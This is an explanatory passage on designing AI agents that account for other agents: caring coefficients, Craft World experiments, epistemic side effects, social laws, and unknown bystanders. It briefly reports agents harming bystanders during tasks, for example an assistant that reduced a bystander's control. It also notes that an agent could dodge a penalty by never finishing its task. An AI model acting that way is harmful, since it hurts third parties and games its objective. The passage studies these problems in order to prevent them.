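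The method therefore depends on good estimates. A player that overestimates the number of traps keeps asking needlessly, and one that underestimates it fails to ask when it should. The experiment was also a favourable case, because both players were truthful and knew exactly how the game would score them.

### Counting those who come next

Alice and Bob's calculation leaves out anyone who needs the kitchen after them. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, include such people by changing the reward of an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent finishes its task and leaves its surroundings in some state s, where others then have to work. With the weight on its own reward set to 1, and later rewards counting as much as earlier ones, it tries to maximise

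own reward + α × Σ P(V) × V(s).

V(s) is how well another agent can expect to do from state s, and P(V) is the probability that this estimate describes the next agent. The researchers call α a caring coefficient. When there is only one other agent, α works like the benevolence weight but can be greater than 1.

For agents that work at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues instead add α times the other agent's reward at every step. They tried this in Craft World, a small grid where two agents must each make a box in a locked factory. There is only one key, and the agents lose a point for each step. One agent learns while the other follows a fixed program.

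| Weight on the other agent | What the learning agent does | Its score | Other's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learning agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90 points, so it will return the key if it gives the other's points just over 1/90 of the weight it gives its own. Letting the other go first loses the agent 8 points and saves the other 8, so the group gains nothing, and the agent does this only if it cares more about the other than about itself.

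More concern for other agents can even reduce the total. In another version, the agents worked one after the other, and the first could carry extra wood to the factory for the next. The first agent lost 12 points by doing this, although the next agent could have fetched the wood itself and lost no more than that. When the first agent's concern for the next had a high enough weight, it still carried the wood.

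Concern for one agent can also harm another. In another test, three agents had to reach an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points if anyone walked through it. A learning agent that gave the owner a weight of 1 walked around the garden. At a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which also forced the third agent to take the longer path.

The formula averages over everyone who might come next, so gains to some agents can outweigh a loss to another. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead consider only whoever would be worst off, or count losses to others but not gains. In one example, six agents use the same doll in turn. The averaging agent leaves it near the majority, and the agent concerned with the worst off leaves it where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. The agent that counts only losses doesn't move it, because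 moving it would take it further from one of the others.

One weakness is that the agent counts its effect on others only when it finishes, so it may avoid a penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the averaging formula if every step has a negative reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and finishing is possible. Different agents' rewards are also hard to compare, since an agent that scores its losses in hundreds would count for more than one that scores the same losses in tens.

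### Agents with different abilities and beliefs

A simpler method is for an agent to imagine that it will be the next user. The conference version of *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) compared this with its own method, in which the agent considers the actual next user, in a simulated kitchen. Both methods led the agent to close the fridge so the food didn't spoil. But when the next cook was allergic to peanuts, an agent that imagined itself returning only wiped the kitchen down, so the next cook couldn't use it. An agent that considered the actual next user took one more step and disinfected it. A tall agent that imagined itself returning also put the salt on a shelf that was inconvenient for a shorter agent.

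*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the method to what others believe. In one experiment, a robot has to cross a kitchen with a wet floor. If it takes the direct route, it knocks over the warning sign, and a person who can't see the water slips and loses 10 points. The robot goes around the sign, losing 2 points, only if it takes into account what the person will know. True beliefs can also lead to harm. In another experiment, the person sees food in an open cupboard and eats it, but the food has expired.

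The researchers wrote the human behaviour in these experiments by hand and left open how a robot would learn it. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds ways to favour the worst-off groups or let a group's members vote, but reports no new experiments.

### Rules set in advance

Agents can avoid much of this estimation by following fixed rules. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) call such rules social laws in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. If every robot keeps to the right of a path, none of them will meet head-on, and they don't need to negotiate or know each other's destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz argue that without such laws, robots might have to negotiate at every step or overwhelm a central controller with requests.

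Their main example is a square grid where robots have to reach changing destinations without colliding. One law makes all the robots move constantly along a single winding loop through every cell. This prevents collisions even if the robots can't sense each other, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

A more flexible law sets up one-way streets with rules for junctions and waiting. It requires that robots can sense others in neighbouring cells and that there are few robots for the size of the grid. On a large grid with n rows, a trip that would take a robot t steps alone takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps may therefore take about three times as long, but the robots can plan their own routes and take far less time than on the loop.

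Social laws can require agents to help each other as well as prevent collisions. Shoham and Tennenholtz mention rules for returning shared tools to their places. In Craft World, a law that every agent must return the key would produce the total of −58 without any agent estimating another's prospects. An agent loses 1 point by returning the key, and this saves 90 points if another agent needs it, so the law would be worthwhile even if that happened only one time in fifty.

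| | What it needs | Useful cooperation it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case calculation | Estimates of need, benefit and cost, and of the effects on others | Help that the agent wrongly judges not worthwhile |
| Social law | Knowledge in advance of what agents can do and may need to do, and obedience | Anything the law bans, even where it would do no harm |

The loop law, for example, requires robots to keep moving, so two robots could not pause to lift an object together. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest setting aside areas for such work under their more flexible laws. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for laws that restrict agents as little as possible while still letting them reach their goals.

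A good law can be hard to find. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if it lets every agent get from any important state to any other, whatever the others do within the law. Finding one is NP-complete in general, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. But designers have to find one only once, as long as the agents and their surroundings don't change.

Such laws also depend on everyone obeying them. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if agents have different designers, following a law may be irrational for some of them. A robot might save five steps by driving on the left, where the others, relying on the law, would not expect it. An agent that recalculates each time whether to obey therefore undermines the predictability that makes the law useful to everyone else.

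### When is it worth calculating?

Calculating also takes time. Doran's tower-building robots spent too long thinking about how to help. The earlier example can show how much time calculating is worth. Suppose a partner shows signs of trouble in half of all cases, and needs help with probability 0.9 when it shows them and 0.3 when it doesn't. Asking a question takes 1 minute.

| Method | Gain if p = 0.9 | Gain if p = 0.3 | Average gain |
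|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Always ask first | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Calculate each time | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

An agent that calculates helps at once in the first half of the cases and asks in the other half. This gains 0.3 minutes more than always asking, so calculation is worthwhile only if it takes less than 18 seconds. If help could save hours instead of minutes, longer calculation could be worthwhile.

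The calculation can grow quickly when a partner has many possible plans. Suppose every task has three methods, each method has three parts, and the parts break down in the same way over three levels. The number of complete plans is then on the order of 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. Kamar and colleagues avoid listing them all by storing the options for each part separately in a tree, whose size is on the order of 9³ = 729. The tree makes the calculation feasible but doesn't improve the accuracy of the probabilities.

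A designer can also do the calculation in advance and give the agent a simple rule, such as "help if the partner has stopped moving, otherwise ask". In the example, the rule would gain the full 2.9 minutes with almost no calculation by the agent, as long as stopping was a reliable sign of trouble. Predicting a good rule for a whole team is harder, as Kim and colleagues found when they tried to predict the best team architecture. It seems sensible to use rules for frequent, similar cases and save calculation for unusual, high-stakes ones.

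### People the agent doesn't know about

An agent may not know whom its actions affect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) argues that any model of a complex real setting will be incomplete, so an agent may cause harm it didn't expect.

Suppose the favour in the original example also has a probability q of delaying an outsider by 15 minutes. Helping unasked then gains 2 − 15q minutes on average, which is positive only if q is below 13%. Asking first gains 2.6 − 9q minutes, which is positive up to 29%, because the agent skips the favours its partner doesn't need. But an agent that doesn't know the outsider exists will set q to zero and help anyway.

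*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent built to serve one person's goals can ignore the harm it does to others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested an assistant that tried to give its user as much control as possible over what happened in a small grid world. This reduced a bystander's control in 106 of 110 layouts. When the assistant gave equal weight to both people's control, the bystander's control increased in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the assistant had to know what actions the bystander could take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

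Alamdari and colleagues' method requires less detail, since the agent doesn't have to know who will come next or how many there will be. The agent still needs a reasonable estimate of what they will want, and a wrong estimate can lead it to do harm. In a version based on tasks instead of rewards, it only has to know which tasks others may want to start and what those tasks require. In one example, the agent had to choose where to leave the key to a mail room that five other agents might use. With a weight of 1 on the other agents, it chose the nearest place, which only two of them could enter. At 5, it chose a place open to four, and at 25, it walked to the common area, where all five could get the key.

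Fixed rules can protect people whom neither the agent nor its designer has identified. A robot that always keeps corridors clear doesn't have to know who will come through, or whether anyone will. But the designer has to foresee that blocked corridors are a problem, and a rule about corridors wouldn't stop the robot from knocking over a warning sign. An agent that considers what others can see might avoid knocking over the sign even if nobody had written a rule about signs.
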